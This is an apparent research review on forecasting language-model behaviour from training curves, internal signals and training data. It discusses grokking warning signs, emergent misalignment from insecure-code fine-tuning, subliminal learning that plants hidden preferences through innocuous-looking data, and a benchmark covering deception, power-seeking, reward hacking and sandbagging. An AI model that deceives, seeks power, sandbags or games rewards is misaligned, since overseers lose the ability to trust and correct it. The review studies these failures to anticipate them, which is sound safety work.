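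Zhao and colleagues cite three papers that predict test scores more directly. Bhagia and colleagues (2025) extrapolate scores from a series of small models. Hu and colleagues (2026) built NeuNeu, a network that forecasts a model's accuracy from signals logged during training. Van Adrichem and colleagues (2026) give small models hints on tests where they would otherwise score near zero. Without the hints, the scores would show no trend to extrapolate, even while the loss was falling.

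The way a test is scored can make a model's score rise steeply even when the model is improving steadily. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the model must get every one right. If its chance of success on each step is 50%, its score would be 0.1%, which would show up as zero on a small test. At 80% per step the score is 11%, and at 90% it is 35%. Forecasters can still use a smooth forecast of the loss to predict the score well if they know how the two are related. They have to learn that relation from other models or checkpoints that have already gone through the steep rise.

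Rare behaviour is harder to forecast from the loss, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose that at one token in 100,000 of the test text, a reply either corrects a mistaken user or agrees with them. If training lowers the probability of the correcting word from 0.9 to 0.5, the loss on that token rises by $\ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59$ nats, but the average loss rises by only 0.000006 nats. Luo and colleagues found that three runs differing only in random seed had final losses with a standard deviation of about 0.001 nats, some 170 times larger than that rise. A forecaster could therefore predict the loss as accurately as the variation between seeds allows and still miss a large change in how often the model corrects mistaken users.

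A low loss also doesn't show whether the model has learned something good. In Kaplan's fine-tuning experiments, a low training loss would mean only that the model had learned to imitate the medical answers it was given, whether sound or harmful. Loss is an incomplete measure even of ability, as the nanoGPT runs with similar losses showed.

The quantity logged during reinforcement learning is closer to behaviour than the loss is. If a program gives 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is a behaviour rate, the share of answers that the program accepts. The reinforcement-learning scores in Tea Leaves are therefore its most direct evidence on forecasting behaviour, and they are much lower than its scores for the loss. They do not cover cheating, which the reward alone cannot reveal.

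A developer can narrow the gap by recording a quantity tied to the behaviour. For flattery, this could be the difference in log-probability between a candid and a flattering reply to the same message, averaged over a fixed set of messages at every checkpoint. Like the firmness that Yao and colleagues measured, this quantity may show a trend before the behaviour rate does. Tea Leaves contains no curves of this kind, so its skill scores may not apply to them.

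## Warning signs before an abrupt change in training

Extending a curve doesn't predict a jump if the curve is flat beforehand. Researchers have therefore looked for other quantities, mostly inside the network, that start to change before the behaviour does. Such a quantity is useful for forecasting only if it changes well before the jump and doesn't change in the same way in runs that never jump. Researchers also have to choose the warning threshold before seeing the results, because afterwards they could find a threshold that almost any fluctuating quantity crossed before the jump.

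### Grokking

Most tests of these signals use grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and gets other examples right only much later. Alethea Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 in small networks trained on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. With a modulus of 97, 60 + 50 gives 13. Researchers train the network on some of the 97 × 97 = 9,409 questions of the form "a + b" and test it on the rest.

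In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on 20% of the questions. It answered these almost perfectly within about 500 steps. Its accuracy on the remaining questions stayed near chance, about 1%, for thousands of steps, then reached 99% at step 14,360 on average.

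Accuracy curves give no warning of the jump in test accuracy. For a long period beforehand, training accuracy is already at 100% and test accuracy is at chance, so a persistence forecast, which predicts no change, is right at nearly every step but badly wrong when the jump comes. The training loss keeps falling during this period because the network can become more confident in answers that are already correct, but it can fall in the same way in a network that only memorises.

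Grokking is a convenient test case because the networks are tiny and the change is large. Researchers can repeat a run many times with different random seeds, the numbers that set the starting weights and the data order.

### Critical slowing down

The idea of an early-warning signal comes from the study of ecosystems and the climate. *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems* (Dylewsky, Lenton and colleagues, 2022) describes its theoretical basis, critical slowing down. A stable system is like a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom after a push. Near some tipping points the bowl flattens, so the ball takes longer to return, and at the tipping point the bowl no longer holds it in place.

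The stable AR(1) model from the section on simple forecasts shows what this does to a series of measurements. A fraction $a$ of any deviation survives each step, and with shocks of variance $\sigma^2$ the series has a variance of $\sigma^2/(1-a^2)$. The correlation between successive values, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, is $a$ itself. As recovery slows, $a$ approaches 1 and the variance rises, even though the shocks are no larger than before:

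| Autocorrelation $a$ | Steps to lose half of a disturbance | Variance, as a multiple of $\sigma^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.78 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 10.3 |

A researcher estimates both quantities in a moving window and looks for a rise, which takes many measurements. With 20 checkpoints in each window, the standard error of the estimated autocorrelation is about 0.19 when $a = 0.5$ and 0.13 when $a = 0.8$. A true rise from 0.5 to 0.8 would then be only 1.3 times the standard error of the difference between the two estimates.

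Developers change the learning rate during training, which can mimic a warning sign. Near a minimum of the loss with curvature $h$, plain gradient descent multiplies a deviation by $1-\eta h$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $h = 50$, cutting $\eta$ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the autocorrelation from 0.5 to 0.95, even with no tipping point nearby. The variance falls by a factor of 13, because the cut also shrinks the random part of each step. A rise in autocorrelation without a rise in variance could therefore be a false alarm, whereas a loss of stability at a constant learning rate raises both.

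Many abrupt changes give no such signal. A change imposed from outside, such as new data or the code change that froze part of the network in the Tea Leaves experiment, does not show up in earlier measurements. A large random shock can push a system from one state to another while both are still highly stable. Sometimes the slowing occurs but barely affects the variable the researcher measures, and sometimes the jump comes only from the way a test is scored.

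Dylewsky and colleagues found this limit in practice. They trained a neural network to recognise approaching transitions in a simulated magnet, then tested it on other systems. Its AUROC reached 0.94 for a simulated spread of desert and 0.97 for simulated sea ice. On abrupt shifts in the output of four large climate models, it ranged from 0.90 to below 0.5, the score expected from guessing. They suggest that many of those shifts were not tipping points of the right kind. They also warn that methods developed on systems known to tip tend to raise too many false alarms elsewhere. The same warning applies to studies of runs chosen because they grokked.

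It also isn't clear that measuring recovery could give warning of grokking. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reviews a theory by Noa Rubin and colleagues in which memorising and generalising are two competing stable states, and the network jumps from one to the other. If so, the first state may still be stable when the network jumps. The weights also keep changing throughout training, so they have no fixed point to recover to. The signals that researchers have tested on grokking mostly measure something other than recovery.

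### Curvature of the loss

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, measures how much the order of two training steps matters. Starting from the current weights, the program updates on batch A and then batch B, which gives weights $\theta_{AB}$. It goes back and updates in the opposite order, which gives $\theta_{BA}$. The signal is the distance between the two results, divided by the lengths of the two steps:

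$$D = \frac{\lVert\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta g_A\rVert\,\lVert\eta g_B\rVert} \approx \frac{\lVert H_B g_A - H_A g_B\rVert}{\lVert g_A\rVert\,\lVert g_B\rVert}.$$

Here $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients on the two batches, and $H_A$ and $H_B$ are the matrices of second derivatives, which describe the curvature of the loss. Where the curvature is zero, the order of the batches makes no difference and $D$ is zero. In the approximation on the right, $D$ rises tenfold if the gradients shrink tenfold while the curvature stays the same, so a rise in $D$ doesn't prove that the curvature has grown.

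Xu trained networks of about 290,000 weights on six arithmetic operations, with three seeds each. The networks grokked on four of the operations, at around step 1,900 to 3,400. The alarm rule required $D$ to exceed both 20 and ten times its early level. In all 12 grokking runs, the alarm went off 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%.

The other two operations, $a^2+ab+b^2$ and $a^3+ab$, never grokked, yet $D$ rose to between 30 and 50 times its early level, well past the tenfold mark. In the grokking runs it rose at least 513-fold, but this difference is visible only afterwards, because the two groups overlap early in training. Operations that normally grok also showed a comparable rise without grokking when Xu switched off weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. Xu concludes that $D$ and the other geometric measures in the study, even combined, do not predict which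 operations will grok.

A second study, Xu's *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), applied the same alarm rule to two new tasks, so this time the threshold was set before the test. One task, SCAN, is to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The other, Dyck, is to count the open brackets at each point in a string of brackets. On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs grokked, and the alarm went off early in 11 of those and not at all in the twelfth. On Dyck, 15 of 16 runs grokked, and the paper reports 14 early alarms in its text but 15 in its table.

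In the slowest runs, the alarm came after less than 5% of the time to grokking. Xu presents this as a long advance warning, but it says little about when the change will come:

| Task | Learning rate | Step of alarm | Step of grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 0.0005 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| SCAN | 0.0005 | 1,500 | 16,000 |
| Dyck | 0.001 | 200 | 2,900 |
| Dyck | 0.001 | 200 | 7,500 |
| Dyck | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 44,000 |
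| Dyck | 0.0001 | 13,500 | 29,000 |

The runs in each pair of rows differ only in their seed. In the last pair, the run whose alarm came much earlier grokked later.

Xu fits a power law to the lead times and proposes it as a guide to when grokking will follow. For SCAN, the law is

$$t_{\text{grok}} - t_{\text{alarm}} = 0.149\; t_{\text{grok}}^{\,1.18}.$$

The fit is close, but the unknown grokking step appears on both sides of the equation, and solving for it after an alarm at step 1,000 gives two answers, roughly 2,600 and 33,000.

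The lead also depends on how grokking is defined. When Xu required at least 98% accuracy in three successive tests, the three Dyck seeds at a learning rate of 0.001 had leads of 2,700, 4,200 and 7,300 steps. A later analysis of the same setting defined grokking as the first step at 95% accuracy and found leads of 400, 1,200 and 800 steps.

Xu reports no false positives on the two new tasks, on the grounds that none of six control runs without weight decay grokked. But a false positive is a rise in the signal in a run that doesn't grok, so the absence of grokking doesn't rule one out. The first study shows that the signal can rise without grokking.

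Experiments that artificially increased $D$ gave mixed evidence on whether curvature also helps to cause grokking. On modular arithmetic, all 27 altered runs grokked at about the usual time. On Dyck, the increase roughly halved the wait. On SCAN, repeated small disturbances shortened the wait by about a third, while one large disturbance prevented grokking within the training budget.

### Spectral entropy

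Truong and colleagues look at the network's activity instead of its loss. Just before it answers, their network represents each question as 128 numbers. Over many questions, these representations may vary in all 128 directions or mainly in a few. If $p_k$ is the share of the variance along direction $k$, the normalised spectral entropy is

$$\tilde H = -\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{128} p_k \ln p_k}{\ln 128}.$$

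The measure is 1 if the variance is equal in every direction and 0 if all of it is in one direction. A value of 0.78, typical at the start of training, corresponds to an even spread over 44 directions, and 0.609 to an even spread over 19. Measuring this adds less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

In ten runs on modular addition, the entropy fell before the network grokked. Truong and colleagues report that it crossed a critical threshold of 0.609 in every run, an average of 1,020 steps before grokking. But 0.609 is the average entropy of those same ten runs at the moment they grokked, and the individual values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. Since the entropy only decreased, a run that grokked at 0.654 had not yet reached the threshold. The lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different rule, a drop of more than 0.05 within five measurements, and nothing indicates that this rule was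 chosen before the runs either.

The study goes further than the others by forecasting the time that remains:

$$\Delta T = 245{,}000\,(\tilde H - 0.609)^{1.65}.$$

At an entropy of 0.70, the formula predicts grokking in about 4,700 steps. The 95% range is roughly 6,000 steps either way, so grokking could come immediately or after more than 10,000 steps. Truong and colleagues tested the formula on each of ten runs after fitting it to the other nine. The average error was 3.2% of the grokking time, but they made these forecasts just before grokking, when guessing "at the next measurement" would have been off by at most 200 steps, or 1.4% of the average run.

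It is fairer to compare the formula with a forecast that uses the average grokking time of past runs. The reported confidence interval for that average implies that grokking times have a standard deviation of about 4,000 steps across runs, while the formula's errors have a standard deviation of about 3,000. On this rough comparison, using the entropy reduces the forecast error by about a quarter. That is a far larger improvement than the size of the weights provided, but much smaller than the headline error suggests.

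A different type of network, a multilayer perceptron, produced a clear false alarm. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold, but it had still not grokked after 80,000 steps. On a harder task, combining permutations of five objects, all ten runs grokked, but the drop rule gave early notice in only five. Truong and colleagues attribute the misses to the short runs, which left little room for a rule that looks back over 1,000 steps. The entropy at grokking was also higher on this task, at 0.655, so a developer would need to complete runs on a new task to find its threshold.

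### Gradient dimensionality and the local learning coefficient

Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, borrows a method from the physics of earthquakes. The program places all the weights on an artificial network of links. Wherever a weight's gradient is in the top tenth, 30% of it spills over to the linked weights, which may push some of them over the limit in turn. The number of spills is the size of the avalanche. Wang compares the largest avalanches $s_{\max}$ in networks with different numbers of weights $N$ and fits

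$$s_{\max} \propto N^{D}.$$

When this "effective dimensionality" $D$ is 0.9, a network ten times as large has avalanches about 8 times as large. When $D$ is 1.2, they are about 16 times as large. (This $D$ is unrelated to Xu's signal, which uses the same letter.) Random gradients give a $D$ of 0.99, a reference point that doesn't depend on the training runs.

The experiment used eight network sizes, from 81 to 2,001 weights, with six seeds each. $D$ averaged 0.90 before the networks learned the task and 1.20 afterwards. It crossed 1 during the transition, and Wang reports no lead time. The measure also needs runs of several network sizes at once, so it can't monitor a single run. The task was XOR, which has only four inputs, and the networks were trained and tested on the same four. The experiment therefore showed abrupt learning, but not the delayed generalisation that defines grokking.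 Wang cites a companion study that reports the same crossing on modular addition and includes control runs that did not grok.

The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many different weights give the same behaviour. It measures how much room there is around the current weights. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher. For small $\epsilon$, leaving out a logarithmic factor,

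$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda},$$

and $\lambda$ is the coefficient. Take a model with two weights. If the loss rises as $x^2+y^2$, the low-loss region is a disc with area proportional to $\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss rises as $x^2$ and $y$ has no effect, the region is a strip with width proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. A lower coefficient means that more combinations of weights work almost equally well. In a real network nobody can compute the volume, so researchers estimate $\lambda$ by taking random steps near the current weights and recording how much the loss rises on average.

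Jesse Hoogland and colleagues (2024) tracked the coefficient in small transformers, including a two-layer language model, and used the plateaus in its curve to divide training into stages. The stages matched changes in what the models could do, some of which barely showed in the loss. This approach identifies stages from the completed curve, so it doesn't give a lead time or a false-alarm rate. A live monitor would need a rule, tested on new runs, for recognising the end of a plateau as it happens.

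### Runs that should grok but do not

In October 2026, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues described a simple way to prevent grokking in its standard setting (*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*). They changed only how they divided the questions between the training and test sets, keeping the network, optimizer, task and number of training questions the same. Because addition gives the same answer in either order, they always put $a+b$ and $b+a$ in the same set. Test accuracy stayed low throughout all ten runs, which used different seeds and splits.

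The new split gives the network less to learn from. The 9,409 questions contain only 4,753 distinct sums if a + b and b + a count as the same sum. A random half of the questions covers about three quarters of those sums, because at least one of the two orders is usually in the training set, while the symmetric split covers only about half. When Tian and colleagues lowered the share of pairs kept together from 100% towards 70%, grokking gradually returned.

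Three common indicators failed to show that these runs were different:

- Brief spikes in the training loss, known as slingshots, which often accompany grokking, still appeared.
- Some frequencies still stood out in a Fourier analysis of the network, as they do when it is building a general method for modular addition, though much less strongly than in runs that grok.
- The number of training questions, which some researchers say must exceed a critical size, was the same as in runs that grok.

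The Fourier measure failed less completely than the other two, since a strict enough threshold might have separated the two kinds of run. Tian and colleagues did not test curvature or spectral entropy. The same problem applies to those signals in principle, because both Xu and Truong and colleagues compute them from training examples, while grokking depends on how the training examples relate to the test examples.

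Tian and colleagues explain grokking by the overlap between the set of weights that fit the training data and the set that fit the test data. If the sets largely coincide, training and test accuracy rise together. If they overlap only partly, training may reach weights that fit the training data early and weights that fit both much later, or never. Nobody can map these sets in a real network, so the overlap is inferred indirectly from how often runs with different settings memorise or generalise. The counterexample does not depend on this explanation, and it would make a good test for any proposed signal because the outcome changes while nearly everything else stays the same.

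### Language models and random seeds

There is much less evidence for large language models. The largest network in Xu's two studies has about 1.5 million weights, and Truong and colleagues list a test on the Pythia language models as future work. Released checkpoints are often too sparse to estimate a change in variance or autocorrelation. For example, the sudden internal change in Pythia-1.4B fell between two of only 19 checkpoints.

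Hong and Hong trained a language model with 3.6 million weights to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They tracked the length of the words it produced, how many were real words, and how the counts varied compared with a standard random process. These measures changed together early in training, when the model began to produce words instead of fragments, but the loss curve showed no obvious break. The result suggests that a model's output can reorganise without an obvious change in the loss. The measures don't give advance warning, because they describe the change as it happens.

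Random seeds limit how precisely anyone can forecast when a change will happen. In five of Truong and colleagues' runs with identical settings, grokking came anywhere from step 9,200 to step 26,500. Larger language models may vary less between seeds. The PolyPythias project (2025) trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds each. Training generally followed a very similar course across seeds, apart from a few outlying runs. But runs that score alike on common language measures may still differ in whether they acquire a rare behaviour.

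Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues (2025) found such a split on synthetic tasks that test whether a model can handle longer inputs than it saw in training. Models succeeded with some random seeds and failed with others, with few results in between, and the share of successes rose gradually with model size. Suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 10%, and the chance of success rises from 20% to 80% as models grow. The average score rises gradually from 26% to 74%, but a developer who trains one model of each size will probably see a jump, and another developer may see it at a different size. In such cases it makes sense to forecast the probability of success, which takes several runs to estimate.

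### The dispute over sudden abilities

Jason Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that large language models have "emergent" abilities that smaller models lack and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. Accuracy on tasks such as arithmetic stayed near chance as models grew, then rose steeply.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps came mostly from all-or-nothing scoring, as in the earlier example of a task with ten steps. When they rescored the models with measures that gave partial credit, most of the jumps turned into smooth curves. Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some jumps might be real, as Hong and Hong note in their review.

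One response to this criticism is that users often need a completely correct answer. A program that is nearly right may not run, so the jump in the strict score is a real change in the model's usefulness, even if the underlying change is smooth. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) gave a stronger response by comparing models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value and then improved, even when measured with continuous scores.

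Hong and Hong offer their own results as further evidence that the jumps are real, since they tracked several continuous statistics. But their measures don't fully avoid making gradual improvement look sudden, because a word counts as correct only if every letter is right.

The two positions call for different forecasting methods. If the scoring creates the jump, a developer can record the probability of the correct answer at each checkpoint and extrapolate the trend. If performance really stays at chance until the loss reaches a certain value, that record will be flat, and the developer has to forecast when the loss will reach the value at which an earlier model improved.

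## Predicting behaviour from the training data before training

Before fine-tuning a model, a developer can base a forecast only on the data, the settings and the current model, since training has not yet produced a curve to extend or checkpoints to search for warning signs. A good forecast at this point would be especially useful, because the developer could change the data before paying for the run or creating a model that behaves badly.

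The obvious forecast is that a model will copy its training examples, so one trained on flattering replies will flatter users. But fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the examples.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on one narrow flaw could make it misaligned in general, meaning that it acted against the wishes and interests of the people it serves. They called this emergent misalignment. Their data included 6,000 coding examples with insecure answers. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which reuses this data, gives an example in which the user asks for a function that copies a file. The code in the answer does this but also lets anyone on the computer alter the copy. After training on such examples, models sometimes gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming.

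Other narrow subjects can have the same effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes three models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial and sports data. On 168 prompts outside those subjects, 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their replies, respectively, were misaligned. Training on Kaplan's harmful medical answers also made models more self-interested.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, with the effect concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models of more than 200 billion weights.

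Studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that most studies still use the original test, whose results depend on a small set of questions, the choice of grader and the thresholds. They measured eight behaviours separately in eight models and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that the effect also varies from question to question.

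A programmer could spot insecure code, but in other cases a reader would find nothing wrong with the training data. Wang and colleagues took examples from a model instructed to love pandas and removed everything that seemed related to pandas. The remaining data included number lists, such as a request to extend "195, 323, 338" and the answer "343, 358, 373". After training on this data, Qwen3-14B mentioned pandas in 30% of its answers about its favourite animal, up from 13% before. Researchers call this effect subliminal learning. GPT-4o failed to detect the bias in the data, even when its instructions explained how such hidden signals work.

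### AlignmentForecastBench

*Alignment Forecasting*, by Chen Yueh-Han and three colleagues, introduces AlignmentForecastBench, a benchmark of more than 5,000 yes-or-no questions. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will make one type of failure more common. The 16 types include sycophancy, deception, power-seeking, reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

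The 32 datasets have about 1,000 examples each and fall into three groups:

- Ten contain a deliberate flaw in one field, such as flattering business advice or medical answers with invented statistics. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and GPT-5 kept only those that had the flaw but would probably get past a safety reviewer.
- Six contain sound answers on subjects such as astronomy and law.
- Sixteen come from two public collections of training examples, UltraChat and Dolci (the post-training data for Olmo 3), with flawed examples making up 0, 10, 25 or 50% of each dataset.

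The researchers measured each failure with 200 multiple-choice questions, sampling 20 answers to each. Each question has four options, one of which, the misaligned option, shows the failure. In a question about sycophancy, for example, a user plans to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned option praises the plan. The score is the share of answers that pick the misaligned option.

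A failure counts as having emerged only if the rise in this score meets two conditions:

1. The rise is statistically significant. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test takes the change on each question, ranks the changes by size, and checks whether the increases outweigh the decreases at the 5% level.
2. The average rise exceeds a floor of $\mu + K\sigma$. Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the change in the same failure when the same model trains on the six sound datasets.

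The researchers chose $K$ separately for each model so that, on average, at most 5% of results from sound datasets left out of the calculation would count as failures. If sound data raised a model's sycophancy score by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and $K$ were 2, the floor would be $0.5 + 2 \times 0.4 = 1.3$ points.

The floor is needed because a change of half a percentage point can be statistically significant with 200 paired questions. It serves the same purpose as Kaplan's comparison with a model fine-tuned on sound data. But the floor is close to zero for very stable models, and 15% of the failures that emerged after training on other data were rises of less than 1 point. A failure therefore counts as "emerged" if the rise was measurable, even if it was not serious.

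The test pairs the five most capable models with nine held-out datasets. The researchers trained 27 of the 45 possible combinations, which gave 426 test questions. The failure emerged in 95 of those questions, or 22%. The researchers fitted their forecaster on 2,336 questions from 12 weaker models and 20 other datasets.

### Four signals and a logistic regression

The forecaster combines four numbers, all available before the target model trains on the new data:

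- Failure frequency: how often this failure emerged in the training runs used for fitting.
- Match: how coherently the data pushes a model towards this failure. GPT-5 searches the dataset, reads 100 to 200 examples and writes a short report. Gemini 2.5 Pro uses the report, some of the examples and a definition of the failure to give a score from 0 to 100. The researchers average five such scores.
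- Breadth: the dataset's highest match score for any of the 16 failures. The idea is that data which strongly encourages one failure may give the model a generally bad character.
- Starting rate: how often the target model already picks the misaligned option.

The researchers rescale each signal to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the fitting data. A logistic regression then adds them up with fixed weights and converts the sum to a probability:

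$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.97 + 0.96\,z_{\text{freq}} - 0.50\,z_{\text{match}} + 2.40\,z_{\text{breadth}} - 0.19\,z_{\text{start}}.$$

If all four signals are average, $p$ is 12%. If frequency, match and breadth are each one standard deviation above average, $p$ rises to 71%.

The negative weight on match is a side effect of using two signals that are almost the same, since match and breadth have a correlation of 0.97. It does not mean that data encouraging a failure makes that failure less likely. Refitting the regression without match hardly changed its accuracy.

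They deliberately chose a simple formula. Decision trees and a small neural network did better than the formula on new datasets with familiar models, but worse on the stronger models in the test.

### Results on new models and datasets

The table gives each forecaster's AUROC (higher is better) and Brier score (lower is better):

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on four signals | 0.801 | 0.134 |
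| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Three frontier models, given results from weaker models | 0.72–0.76 | – |
| Failure frequency alone | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| Inkling, an open model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| 17 frontier models, prompted directly | 0.48–0.65 | – |
| The target model, forecasting its own behaviour | 0.448 | – |
| A forecast of 22% for every question | 0.5 | 0.173 |

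The last row, a constant forecast, is the natural baseline. The logistic regression's error is 23% smaller, a skill of 0.23. A constant forecast of 25%, the failure rate in the fitting data, would have scored almost the same as this baseline, so the regression's lead does not come from knowing the test set's failure rate in advance.

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases nearly as well when given the four signals, but its probabilities were so poorly calibrated that it did worse than the constant forecast. The target models forecast their own behaviour poorly, but this is weak evidence about self-knowledge because they were also less capable than the other forecasters.

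Half of the improvement over the constant forecast comes from failure frequency alone, which contains no information about the dataset. A developer choosing between datasets needs to know which one will cause a given failure. Among cases involving the same failure, failure frequency is constant, so its AUROC was exactly 0.5. Adding the starting rate raised the AUROC to 0.70, and adding the two signals from the data raised it to 0.79. Reading the data with a language model therefore helps, although asking such a model directly for a forecast does not.

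The forecaster is much worse at telling models apart. For a given dataset and failure, the only input that differs between models is the starting rate, and its weight is not statistically significant once the error bars account for questions that share a dataset. The researchers describe their system as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is. The forecast barely depends on the model, so testing it on stronger models is less demanding than it sounds. In the fitting data, the interaction between model and dataset accounted for up to 40% of the variation in outcomes, though some of that is noise.

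The reported uncertainty is also too small. One standard error either side of the AUROC gives a range of 0.774 to 0.827, but this treats the 426 questions as independent, although they come from 27 training runs and nine datasets, six of them based on UltraChat. When the researchers redrew the split at random 200 times, holding out both models and datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, with a median of 0.82. The forecaster is clearly better than chance, but its AUROC on new datasets could differ considerably from 0.80.

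Fine-tuning a few weaker models on the same data is a practical alternative. Showing the outcomes to three frontier models raised their AUROCs from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, and most of the gain came from the first weaker model. The logistic regression, which used no such trial runs, still did better.

### Using the model's internal activations

The methods described so far do not examine the inside of the target model. Anyone with access to its weights can also record its activations, the numbers that each layer computes while the model processes text. Activations on the training data may reveal patterns that a person reading the data would miss.

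#### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a trait such as flattery. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it is the difference between the average activations of two groups of responses. One group shows the trait and the other does not:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{no trait}}.$$

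A developer can measure how strongly a training example expresses a trait by projecting its activations $h_i$ onto the trait's direction $v$, which gives $h_i \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert$. A high average over the dataset suggests that training will strengthen the trait. The average needs a baseline, such as the model's own answers to the same prompts, because the subject of the text can also affect the projection.

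A forecast of this kind assumes that the direction still has the same meaning after training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some support, because directions taken from early pretraining checkpoints still changed the intended trait when added to the post-trained model's activations. This shows that a direction can control a trait, but it doesn't measure how accurately projections of new datasets forecast behaviour. Kaplan's internal reading for power-seeking moved even when the medical advice was sound, which is a reason for caution.

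#### Adding the data's average activation

Wang and colleagues simulate the effect of training without changing any weights. They run the training examples through the model, record the activation at the last token of each, and average these activations at every layer $l$ to get $\bar h^{(l)}$. While the model answers test questions, they add a multiple $c$ of this average to its normal activation $a^{(l)}$:

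$$\tilde a^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + c\,\bar h^{(l)}.$$

The behaviour rate of this altered model is the forecast. On the two models they timed, the method took between 10 and 27% of the computing time of fine-tuning. For Qwen3-14B and four datasets with hidden preferences, the results were:

| Hidden preference | Rate before training | Forecast | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
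| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Two forecasts are close, the Reagan forecast is in the right direction but far too low, and the New York forecast is in the wrong direction. Adding up the errors gives a skill of 0.12 relative to a forecast of no change. The geometric mean used in Tea Leaves gives 0.48.

The New York error arose partly because the method failed to predict a general effect of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ordinary data without the hidden preference cut the rate even further, to 0.8%, so this general effect accounts for most of the fall.

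The choice of $c$ also favours forecasts of an increase. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and kept the one that produced the strongest expression of the behaviour while leaving the model coherent. Since $c = 0$ reproduces the original model, this rule can hardly ever produce a forecast of a decrease. They also chose $c$ separately for each case, so these results are not a test on held-out data.

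Wang and colleagues also forecast how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers to prompts designed to defeat its safety training. Across four datasets, their average error was 4.0 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for a forecast of no change. Training on Betley's insecure code raised the unsafe rate from 40.8% to 45.4%, but training on secure code raised it to 47.9%, so this experiment showed no extra harm from the security flaws.

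#### Comparing preferred and rejected answers

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, study data for direct preference optimization. They look for concepts that are more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones, on the assumption that training will strengthen them:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the model's activations, breaks the activations down into features. Many features correspond to a recognizable concept, such as refusing a request. The researchers group features that tend to appear together.
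2. They group the training examples by the concepts that appear in either answer.
3. For each example, a feature scores +1 if it appears only in the chosen answer, −1 if it appears only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise.
4. They average these scores within a group of examples and subtract the average for all other examples. Suppose refusal features average −0.3 on dangerous requests and 0 elsewhere. The forecast is that training will make refusals of dangerous requests rarer.

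Bhalla and colleagues used Dolci's preference data to forecast changes in features, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on that data and compared the model's answers before and after training. The forecast changes correlated with the actual changes, with an $R^2$ of 0.9. A version that began with groups of similar prompts had an $R^2$ of 0.58, perhaps because many of those groups made up only about 0.1% of the data.

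These forecasts were made before the outcome, but the test covered only one model and one dataset, and its prompts came from the same dataset. A high correlation also doesn't show that the forecasts are the right size, because forecasts exactly half as large as the real changes would still correlate perfectly with them ($R^2 = 1$).

The method did reveal behaviour that would matter to a developer. It indicated that Dolci rewards compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model refused fewer of them. It also pointed to four more specific problems that all got worse after training: flattery in answers about physics, questionable fan fiction, invented web links on sensitive topics, and recognition of benchmark questions. Bhalla and colleagues picked out these examples as especially striking, so the examples don't show how often the method's warnings are right.

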